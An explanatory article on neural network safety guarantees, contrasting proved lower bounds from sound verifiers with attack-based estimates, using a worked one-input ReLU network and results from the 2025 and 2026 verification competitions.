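# When Machine Learning Safety Guarantees Are Real Guarantees and When They Are Estimates

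## What a safety guarantee about a neural network says

A safety guarantee for a neural network is a statement that the network's output has some property for every input in a stated set. For example, an image classifier keeps its label when someone alters the pixels slightly, or a network estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part stays within an expected range. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove such statements, and they have held an annual competition between their tools since 2020. Other researchers measure the same properties by testing. Both groups publish numbers under names like "robustness" and "bound", but proved and measured numbers support very different conclusions.

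A neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. It repeats this through several layers to produce a final list of numbers. In a classifier, the final list holds one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. A network that classifies handwritten digits might take 784 pixel brightnesses and return ten scores. The margin, written g(x), is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If the digit 7 scores 5.1 and the digit 1 scores 3.8, the margin of 7 over 1 is 1.3. With ten classes there are nine rivals and therefore nine margins, and the prediction changes when the smallest margin falls below zero.

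Very small changes to an input can push the margin below zero. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to find such changes for every sample in every network they studied, and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Random noise is a poor test for this weakness. On one of their digit classifiers, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) caused an error on every image, while random noise more than four times as large caused errors on 4.3 percent. They described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits.

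A guarantee against small changes must define "small". It usually does so with a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance e of an original input x0. The ball's shape depends on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so a ball of radius 8/255, a common choice for small colour photographs, allows every pixel to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps at once. The ℓ2 norm gives ordinary Euclidean distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixels.

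### The claim and its quantifier

The robustness claim about a classifier reads:

for every x within distance e of x0, g(x) > 0.

This is a specification, the exact mathematical statement a verifier has to prove. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) writes the general form as h(x) > 0 for all x in a region C, where the choice of h and C determines the safety property.

The quantifier, "for every", covers infinitely many inputs, including ones that nobody has tried and ones that no camera would produce. It is easy to confuse the claim with two weaker ones, that g(x) is positive for 99.9 percent of the ball and that g(x) is positive at every input some test visited. Both can be true while the claim is false, since a single x in the ball where g(x) is zero or less refutes it. The claim also doesn't establish that the prediction at x0 is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues,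 2026) points out that if the model is confidently wrong there, a guarantee only ensures that it stays confidently wrong nearby.

The minimum adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change to x0 that changes the prediction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls it the minimum adversarial distortion, and *DeepFool* (2015) calls it the robustness of the classifier at a point. The robustness claim is true for every e below this distance and false for every e above it, so knowing the exact distance would settle the claim at every radius. Computing this distance is hard. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) notes that verification of this kind is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

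### A worked network

For a small enough network one can find the distance by hand. The following one takes a single number x between −1 and 1 and chooses between two classes. The original input is x0 = 0, and the margin is

g(x) = 1 − 0.2x − 2000[ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)].

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a standard nonlinear function in neural networks. ReLU(u) equals u when u is positive and zero otherwise, so each ReLU term is zero until x passes a threshold and then changes linearly with x. The three thresholds are 0.5, 0.501 and 0.502. The sum of the terms rises from zero at x = 0.5 to 0.001 at x = 0.501, falls back to zero at x = 0.502, and stays there because the slopes 1, −2 and 1 cancel.

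The graph of the margin is a gently falling line with one narrow dip. It starts at 1.2 on the left edge, passes through 1 at x0, and reaches 0.9 at x = 0.5. It then falls with a slope of −2000.2 to −1.1002 at x = 0.501, rises to 0.8996 at x = 0.502, and declines gently to 0.8 on the right edge. On a graph 20 centimetres wide, the dip would be a fifth of a millimetre across.

The margin must fall by 0.9 to reach zero. At a slope of −2000.2, that happens about 0.00045 beyond 0.5, so the minimum adversarial distance is about 0.50045. The margin turns positive again at about 0.50155, so the inputs that change the prediction fill a strip 0.0011 wide, about 1/1,800 of the whole interval. The robustness claim is true for e = 0.5 but false for e = 0.6, even though more than 99.9 percent of the inputs in the larger ball keep the same prediction.

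The dip is artificial, but larger networks can contain something similar. Zhou's team trained 26 models, some of them small vision transformers, to contain a total of 206 counterexamples that standard search methods fail to find.

### Upper and lower bounds

An attack is a program that searches the ball for an input that changes the prediction. If it finds one, the distance to that input is an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance, because the smallest change that works cannot be larger than one already found. An attack on the worked network that finds x = 0.501 proves that the minimum distance is at most 0.501.

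A safety guarantee requires a proven lower bound, meaning a size below which no change to the input can alter the prediction. For the worked network, 0.5 is a lower bound. So is 0.1, but it leaves most of the safe region uncertified. A certified radius is a distance within which, according to a method, no change can alter the prediction, so it is useful only if it is a lower bound. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that attack-based testing supplies upper bounds, whereas security guarantees require lower bounds.

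An attack's overshoot can be measured when the true distance to the nearest adversarial example can be computed. Carlini and colleagues ran a strong attack on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They then used an exact verifier, Reluplex, to check repeatedly whether any adversarial example lay within a given distance. Each check halved the gap between the largest distance proved safe and the smallest known to be unsafe, and they stopped when the gap was below 0.001. (The same procedure on the worked network, starting from 0 and 0.501, needs nine rounds to place the distance between 0.50002 and 0.501.) For the ordinary version of their classifier under the ℓ∞ norm, the search finished in 38 of 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038.

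That is a good result for the attack, and it supports using attacks as a rough measure. But in many cases the true distance was 30 or 40 percent smaller than the distance the attack found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Every such error makes the network look safer than it is. The comparison also covers only a tiny network, and only the cases the verifier could finish.

A failed attack gives no bound. Suppose an attack on the worked network starts at 0, computes the slope, and moves in steps of 0.2 in the direction that lowers the margin. It visits 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, records margins of 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.80, and stops at the edge. The dip lies between two of the points it visits, so it would record the same margins if the dip did not exist.

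A bound provably lies on one known side of the true value, under stated assumptions, while an estimate should lie near the true value but may fall on either side. For the worked network, 0.52 would be a decent estimate of the distance, less than 4 percent off. But it would be false as a certified radius, because a ball of that size contains the entire strip of inputs that change the prediction. Estimating a lower bound instead of the distance doesn't solve this problem. "An estimate of a bound is not a bound", Goodfellow wrote of CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues compute from randomly sampled gradients.

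### Gradient masking

The gradient at an input is the list of slopes that describe how the output responds to a small change in each input number. Most strong attacks follow it. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are small or uninformative even though nearby inputs still change its prediction. The worked network is a clear example because its slope at x0 is −0.2, the same as everywhere else outside the dip, and gives no indication of the plunge.

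*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term "gradient masking" for a category of defences and described a way around them. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the target, uses the substitute's gradients to craft adversarial inputs, and feeds those inputs to the target. The attack works because masking hides the gradients that help an attacker find adversarial examples but doesn't remove the examples themselves.

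Defences that rely on masked gradients have repeatedly passed their developers' own tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

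*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a more recent example of this pattern. It studied a classifier that combines predictions from several of its layers over noisy copies of the image. Under a standard set of attacks with radius 8/255, the classifier correctly classified about 62 percent of test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Zhang's team made a simplified model that used a plain average in place of the unusual step that combined the layers' scores. They built attacks from this model's gradients, averaged over the random noise, and applied them to the original classifier. Its accuracy fell to 11 percent. Both figures are upper bounds on the same defence's true accuracy under attack, and the second is tighter.

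Some symptoms of masking are easy to test for. Athalye and colleagues list several, including random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. The worked network has this symptom, since on average five or six of 10,000 random points between −1 and 1 would land in the strip. Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them because, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, the list may not cover every case.

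### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property to check, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property of the kind it handles. Definitions of completeness vary, and Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample whenever the property is false.

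Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound, because it never declares anything proved, but it is useless. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a program that runs an attack and answers "true" whenever the attack fails is complete. Where no adversarial example exists, no attack will find one, so the program answers "true" to every true claim. It is also unsound, since with the 0.2-step attack it would wrongly certify the worked network at e = 0.6.

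Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete. They enclose the network's possible outputs in a larger, simpler set and check whether the property holds throughout that set. If the enclosure is too loose, the verifier can't prove the property even when it is true. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, calls this a "don't know" state.

The annual competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One error therefore cancels fifteen correct answers. The previous year's contest included SobolBox, a tool close to the attack-based program above. It samples inputs, refines the extremes it finds, and reports that a property holds when the sampled outputs look safe. That answer is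 described as "high-confidence but unsound" in the tool's own description. SobolBox finished last of seven tools in the main track, with 55 results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, compared with 5 and 2 for the next two tools, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

When two tools disagree, the organisers side with the one claiming a violation only if it supplies a valid counterexample. This rule makes sense because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, whereas no number of runs can confirm that a property holds for every allowed input. Counterexamples still have to be checked, because the attack that produces them can be faulty. An early version of the report by Zhang and colleagues contained a bug that let the attack make changes ten times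 larger than the rules allowed, and they now recommend a separate script that only tests the saved examples.

A certificate is the output of a method meant to prove a property, such as a certified radius for one input. If the method is unsound, its certificates may be false, and a false certificate looks the same as a true one.

### Four questions for any claim

When a paper reports that a classifier is certified to radius 0.5, the guarantee usually covers inputs within 0.5 of one particular image, measured in one particular norm. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) warns that such guarantees are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image, which can look much the same as the original but be far from it in pixel terms. For the worked network, the guarantee covers every real number from −0.5 to 0.5.

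A safety guarantee applies to a particular system, which may not be the one that is deployed. The proof for the worked network concerns a formula in exact arithmetic. A deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, and the order can vary with the hardware and even between runs. Szász and colleagues argue that this makes the deployed network a different mathematical object from the one that verifiers analyse. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. Its certificate applies to the vote and does not carry over to the underlying network.

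A safety guarantee depends on assumptions. Common ones are that the attacker can alter the input but not the training data, that the function is as smooth as the theorem requires, and that the certifying program has no bugs.

A guarantee may also be probabilistic. The worked network's guarantee at 0.5 does not depend on chance, but a smoothing certificate relies on a finite number of random draws. It therefore comes with a confidence level, and unlucky draws can produce a false radius.

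## How sound bounds are computed and why they are loose

A sound verifier usually computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, and a positive bound proves the robustness claim. The bound is loose if the true minimum margin is far above it. Much of the research on verification is about tightening these bounds without using too much computing time.

### Interval propagation

The method that needs the least computation starts with the interval of allowed inputs and works out the smallest and largest result of each operation in the network. Adding [1, 2] to [3, 5] gives [4, 7]. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends, and ReLU turns [−1.5, 0.5] into [0, 0.5]. If the interval at one step contains every value the network can produce there, so does the interval at the next step. The final interval therefore contains every possible margin, and its lower end is a sound bound.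 The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

For the worked network on the interval from −e to e, all three ReLU terms are exactly zero as long as e is at most 0.5. The lower bound there is 1 − 0.2e, which is 0.9 at e = 0.5. Just beyond that point, the first ReLU term ranges from 0 to e − 0.5 while the others stay at zero, so the bound becomes

1 − 0.2e − 2000(e − 0.5).

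This bound is still about 0.1 at e = 0.5004 and reaches zero at about 0.50045, so widening the interval until the bound fails certifies almost the whole minimum adversarial distance. Interval propagation is exact here because both falling parts of the formula reach their lowest values at the same input, x = e.

That is a lucky case. Suppose the factor in front of the bracket is 500 instead of 2000. The dip now bottoms out at a margin of 0.3998, so the network is safe on all of [−1, 1]. In one interval pass over [−1, 1], the three ReLU terms range from zero up to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.498. The lower end of the margin combines the worst value of each part:

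0.8 − 500(0.5 − 2 × 0 + 0.498) = −498.2.

The verifier has to answer "unknown", even though no input produces this combination. The first and third terms reach their maximum only at x = 1, where the second term is 0.499 and cancels them. The intervals give each term's range but omit the fact that all three terms depend on the same x.

Splitting the interval fixes this. If every piece has a positive lower bound and the pieces together cover [−1, 1], the claim holds on the whole interval. The pieces [−1, 0] and [0, 0.5] pass without further splitting, with bounds of 1 and 0.9, but [0.5, 1] needs many more splits. The ReLU terms cancel exactly to the right of the dip, yet the interval calculation still subtracts 1000w from the margin on a piece of width w. Pieces there narrowly fail at a width of 1/1,024 and pass at 1/2,048. Repeated halving ends with 1,025 pieces, whose lowest bound is about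 0.17.

So a network with one input and three ReLUs needs 2,049 interval passes, including the failed ones. Splitting inputs is impractical for images, because halving the range of each of 784 pixels just once gives 2^784 pieces. Verifiers tend to split inputs only when a network has few of them. PyRAT, a tool that Kaulen and colleagues describe, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

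### Linear relaxation

CROWN and its successors track how each neuron depends on the input and bound every ReLU above and below by straight lines. This is a relaxation, which replaces the true set with a simpler one that encloses it.

Let z be the number entering a ReLU, and suppose that z lies between l and u. If l is zero or more, or u is zero or less, a single straight line describes the ReLU exactly. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, where l is negative and u is positive, so the bend in the ReLU falls inside the range. Over that range,

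αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Because the graph bends upwards, it never rises above this line. The lower line passes through the bend and, for any permitted α, stays on or below the graph on both sides.

To bound the margin from below, the verifier replaces each negatively weighted ReLU with its upper line and each positively weighted ReLU with its lower line. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin, and its minimum over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. In a deeper network, the verifier makes these replacements layer by layer, working back from the output. It must also compute a range for every hidden neuron, either by interval propagation or by applying the same method to the earlier layers.

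On the modified network over [−1, 1], all three neurons are unstable. For the first, z ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. At z = 0, where the ReLU bends, the upper line is at 0.375 and the ReLU is at zero. The weight of 500 turns this difference into an error of 187.5 in the margin. A common rule sets α to zero when the negative part of the range is longer than the positive part. This gives an overall bound of −498.2, no better than the interval bound. The best α, about 0.25, raises the bound to −373.6.

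The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, searches for good values of α by gradient ascent. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the bound is sound wherever the search stops, and a poor search only makes it looser. A gradient-based attack, by contrast, misses a counterexample if it stops in a bad place.

A bound of −373.6 is still useless. Linear bounds become useful when the neurons are stable. On the piece [0.502, 1], all three ReLUs are on, so the linear bounds are exact, the slopes cancel, and the method returns the true minimum of 0.8. Interval propagation returns −497.2 on the same piece.

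### Branch and bound

Branch and bound creates such pieces by choosing an unstable neuron and treating its "off" and "on" cases separately. In the modified network, this splits the input interval at that neuron's threshold.

| Piece | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Whole interval, −1 to 1 | −373.6 | Split the first neuron |
| First neuron off, −1 to 0.5 | 0.9 | Proved |
| First neuron on, 0.5 to 1 | −0.1 | Split the second neuron |
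| Second neuron off, 0.5 to 0.501 | 0.3998 | Proved |
| Second neuron on, 0.501 to 1 | 0.3998 | Proved |

Three final pieces are enough instead of 1,025, and the smallest of their bounds equals the true minimum margin. The third neuron is still unstable in the last piece, but the relaxation is tight enough there that the verifier doesn't need to split it.

The method is sound because the off and on cases together cover every input. It is also complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. Once the verifier has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network is linear on each piece, so the verifier can find the exact minimum and an input that attains it. On the original worked network with e = 0.6, the piece from 0.5 to 0.501 has a minimum of −1.1002 at x = 0.501, which is a real counterexample. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved their verifier complete in essentially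 this way, by splitting every ReLU and solving the linear problem remaining in each case.

In an image classifier with thousands of inputs, fixing a hidden neuron cuts the ball along a surface instead of at a single threshold. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the β-CROWN part of the tool builds these conditions into the bound calculation, which runs on graphics processors. It can also tighten the relaxation with further linear constraints called cutting planes.

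Splitting can produce too many pieces to check, because n unstable neurons can have up to 2^n combinations of off and on. Only four of the eight combinations can occur in the worked example, but such a reduction isn't guaranteed for other networks. The amount of splitting also depends on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, a program used to create one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

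### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If L is known, no search is necessary, because moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. The margin therefore stays positive as long as d is less than the starting margin divided by L.

The worked network has a margin of 1 at x0 and a steepest slope of 2000.2, which certifies a radius of 0.0005. This radius is sound but only about a thousandth of the true distance, because the calculation allows for the margin falling at the steepest slope from x0 onward. The margin actually falls at a rate of 0.2 until the input reaches 0.5. The bound for the modified network is also loose. Its constant of 500.2 certifies a radius of 0.002, although no input in [−1, 1] changes the prediction.

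With several classes, L is usually the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, and a change to the input can lower the winning score while raising a rival's. Brau and colleagues therefore divide the margin by √2 L for Euclidean distance and by 2L for the ℓ∞ norm. In the digit example from the first section, 7 beats its rival 1 by 1.3. If 1 is the closest rival and the scores have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is 1.3/√2, or about 0.92.

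Most standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant (those with attention layers are an exception), but its value is unknown after ordinary training. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a simple upper bound. For Euclidean distance, a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the proof in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The first layer stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its constant, the second layer stretches the result by at most its constant, and so on.

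The product is sound but can be very pessimistic. The first layer of the worked network copies x to three neurons, which stretches distances by √3. The output weights are −2000, 4000 and −2000, and they can stretch a vector by at most 2000√6, or about 4,899. The product is about 8,485, and the direct term −0.2x adds 0.2 to the bound. The resulting certified radius is 0.00012, a quarter of what the true constant gives. The product is too large because the two layers' worst cases can't happen together. The first layer always moves the three neurons' inputs in the same direction, but the output changes most when the second neuron moves in the opposite direction to the other two.

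Overestimating the constant makes a bound looser but never unsound. For example, Luo and colleagues report that earlier papers gave a constant of 1 for the sigmoid and the softmax, two common functions whose exact constants are 1/4 and 1/2. Certificates that used the larger values were smaller than necessary but still true. An underestimate would have made them unsound.

Lipschitz-by-design networks fix L in advance, so it doesn't have to be found. Designers typically build every layer with a constant of at most 1, for instance by using weight matrices that never lengthen a vector. A formula called the Cayley transform turns freely adjustable numbers into such a matrix, so training can change the weights without breaking the constraint. The product of the layers' constants is then at most 1, and a single run of the network gives both the prediction and its certificate.

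Rescaling an existing network doesn't increase its certified radius. Dividing the worked network's margin by 2000.2 reduces its constant to 1 but also reduces the margin at x0 to 0.0005, so the radius stays the same. To increase the radius, training has to produce large margins while the constraint holds. Even then, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance wherever the scores change more slowly than the constraint permits.

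### What NP-completeness implies

All these methods either give a loose bound or may need a very long search. Katz and colleagues gave a general reason for this by translating the logic problem 3-SAT into questions about ReLU networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.

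In the translation, each variable becomes an input with the value 0 or 1, and "not b" becomes 1 − b. If p, q and r are the three entries of a clause, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the clause values gives the total number of satisfied clauses. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the network output the full number of clauses. A fast and exact method for answering such questions about networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP.

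The network must also rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The device printed in the Reluplex paper fails to do this, because it outputs 0 at an input of 0.5 and the accompanying constraint allows 0. The expression x − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) works because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The theorem still holds, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proved hardness even for networks with a single layer. It traced the difficulty to the ReLUs rather than the input values. Once the on-off state of every ReLU is known, the remaining problem is linear, and standard methods solve it quickly.

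Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. If one exists, the counterexample itself is a short proof. A guarantee requires a proof that none exists, and nobody knows a form of proof for this that is always short. A branch-and-bound proof, for instance, may have to list exponentially many pieces.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so it can't be used to predict how long a particular network will take to verify. The ACAS Xu networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have 300 ReLUs each and so about 10^90 on-off combinations. Verifying their properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem, and the winner needed less than three seconds for most of them. Four tools solved every problem in another benchmark,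 which consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into networks much as in the hardness proof.

Running times on larger image classifiers support the view that complete verification is far too slow for real-time use on networks of interesting size. Brau and colleagues attribute this to NP-completeness, but that theorem alone doesn't establish it. The theorem also doesn't limit incomplete methods such as interval propagation.

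P versus NP remains open, so a fast, sound and complete verifier is still mathematically possible. Some researchers made a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, meaning time whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists the hypothesis among its background assumptions and notes that it implies lower bounds on running time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents such an algorithm with a computer-checked proof. Claims that exact verification must take exponential time have therefore lost their support if they relied on the hypothesis, but the NP-completeness result did not rely on it.

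The refutation doesn't speed up today's verifiers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just runs an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also gave one answer that the organisers penalised. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108.

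These percentages don't apply to networks in general. The participants proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which to include, and each problem had to fit a time limit. Some proposers also removed easy cases. For one set of classifiers that sort small photographs into 100 classes, the proposers left out every image that plain CROWN could verify, and α,β-CROWN solved 80 percent of the rest.

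The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of its properties, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. The network in a drone-control benchmark is listed with 275 parameters, yet only two tools proved any of that benchmark's 68 true properties. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how large the input region is and how many neurons are unstable within it.

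SuperSimple, one of the entrants, runs a standard attack and then computes CROWN-style bounds without branch and bound, so its results give a rough idea of what splitting contributes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. Some of the difference may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness at a stated radius. To raise it, researchers use certified training, which optimizes networks for good provable bounds as well as correct predictions. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained this way, with radii in the ℓ∞ norm. CNN-7 is a convolutional image classifier, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each network was tested on 10,000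 images, and the verifier, α,β-CROWN, could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each image.

| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
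| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

A timeout means the verifier ran out of time with some pieces still undecided. It had neither found a counterexample nor ruled one out, so the image doesn't count as certified. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that the network classifies correctly and robustly. Adding the timeouts, as in the last column, gives an upper bound.

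At radius 8/255, the two bounds for CNN-7 are only 1.34 percentage points apart, so loose bounds at verification time explain very little of the drop from 57.19 percent standard accuracy to 35.49 percent certified accuracy. For at least 20 percent of the test images, the network gives the right answer but an adversarial example exists within the radius. The standard accuracy is also low compared with that of ordinary classifiers, which score well above 90 percent on CIFAR-10.

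At 2/255 the timeouts matter much more. The wide network's true robustness could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 percent, and the narrow network's anywhere from 66.04 to 72.62 percent, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two even though it appears to be almost six points less robust.

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems timed out, using nearly 35 days of running time. The competition included 60 problems from this collection, chosen to favor slow and unsolved ones, with an average time limit of six minutes each. The winner solved 38 of them, while SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and completed no proofs.

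## Why a local linear approximation is not a bound

Complete verifiers can spend many minutes on a single image. A much faster method uses only the margin and its gradient at x0, which take one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute. It approximates the margin as a linear function and calculates where that function reaches zero.

### The first-order estimate

Close to x0, the margin nearly follows its tangent. For a small change d to the input,

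g(x0 + d) ≈ g(x0) + ∇g(x0) · d,

where ∇g(x0) is the gradient. Among all changes of Euclidean length e, the one pointing directly against the gradient lowers the right-hand side most, by e times the gradient's length. The tangent therefore reaches zero at a distance of

e ≈ g(x0) / ‖∇g(x0)‖.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute slopes, because every pixel can change at once. With several rival classes, the estimate is the smallest ratio among them.

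If the scores are linear functions of the input, this formula gives the exact minimum adversarial distance. For other classifiers, *DeepFool* applies it repeatedly, moving to the point where the tangent reaches zero and computing a new tangent there, until the prediction changes. Like other successful attacks, it finds a real adversarial example, so the distance to that example is an upper bound on the minimum. A robustness estimate that uses only the first ratio does not come from an actual adversarial example and is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

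The worked network has a margin of 1 and a slope of −0.2 at x0, so the estimate is 1/0.2 = 5. No point in the interval from −1 to 1 is that far from x0, so the estimate implies that the whole interval is safe. The true distance is 0.50045, about a tenth of the estimate. Repeating the linear approximation, as DeepFool does, doesn't help here. If DeepFool ignored the edges of the interval, it would jump to x = 5, where the formula for the margin gives exactly zero, and after its usual 2 percent overshoot it would report 5.1, a valid upper bound but about ten times the true distance.

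The estimate can also be too small. In the modified network from the previous section, the dip is shallower and no input in the interval changes the prediction. At x0 = 0.5005, on the side of the dip, the margin is 0.65 and the slope is −500.2, so the estimated distance to a change in prediction is 0.0013.

### Two meanings of "linear approximation"

Papers use "linear approximation" for both tangents and the lines of a relaxation, such as those in CROWN. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists "Linear Approximation of ReLU Networks" among the methods that compute bounds. It lists DeepFool, which also relies on a linear approximation, among the attacks, and notes that attacks can't be used directly to certify a network.

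A tangent touches the function at one point, and nothing limits the gap between them elsewhere. A relaxation instead uses lines that enclose the function over a whole region.

Over the interval from −1 to 1, the input z to the first neuron of the worked network ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, and at x0 it is −0.5. The tangent to the ReLU at z = −0.5 is a flat line at zero. That is a valid lower line (the case α = 0 in the previous section), but this neuron has a negative weight in the margin, so it needs an upper line. The tangent is not one, because the ReLU rises above it to 0.5 at the end of the range.

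With tangents for all three neurons, the margin becomes 1 − 0.2x, whose minimum on the interval is 0.8. The true minimum is −1.1002, and the relaxation gives a lower bound of about −1,497, even with the best α. The tangent estimate is much closer to the true minimum but lies above it, so using it as a lower bound would certify a false claim. The relaxation's bound is valid but negative, so the result is "unknown".

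### Turning the estimate into a bound

A tangent can support a proof if something limits how quickly the function bends away from it. Suppose the gradient provably changes by at most M per unit of distance throughout the ball. At a distance t from x0, the margin then falls at a rate of at most ‖∇g(x0)‖ + Mt. Adding up these rates from 0 to e gives

g(x) ≥ g(x0) − ‖∇g(x0)‖e − (M/2)e²

for every x within distance e of x0. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, solve for the distance at which the right-hand side reaches zero, which is a certified radius.

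Take a smooth classifier with the same margin and gradient as the worked network at x0, and suppose M = 10. The equation is

1 − 0.2e − 5e² = 0,

and its positive solution is about 0.428. (The unrounded value is 0.4277, so a certificate should round down to 0.427.) With M = 0, the formula returns the original estimate of 5. With M = 100 the radius is 0.139, and with M = 10,000 it is 0.014. For large M, a hundredfold increase in M shrinks the radius about tenfold.

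A limit on curvature can also prove that an adversarial example exists, because it limits how far the margin can rise above its linear approximation. Entesari and colleagues tested a six-layer classifier that labelled 56.19 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, they certified that 47.16 percent of the images were classified correctly and robustly, and proved that another 6.45 percent were classified correctly but had an adversarial example. True robust accuracy was therefore between 47.16 and 49.74 percent. An ordinary attack lowered the upper bound to 48.46 percent.

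This argument doesn't apply to ReLU networks. The worked network's slope jumps from −0.2 to −2000.2 at x = 0.5, so no finite M holds on a ball containing that point. Measuring the curvature at x0 would not reveal the problem, because the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the three kinks. The measured value would be M = 0, and the formula would again give 5.

A tangent is exact on a ball that contains no kinks, but relying on this requires a proof that there are none. For the network in the worked example, we proved this with interval propagation up to e = 0.5.

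Rounding off the kinks makes M finite, but M may still be very large. If a designer spread each kink of the network in the worked example over a width of 0.0001, the slope at the middle kink would change by 4000 over that width, so M would be at least 40 million. The certified radius would then be about 0.0002, less than half the radius that the Lipschitz constant gives.

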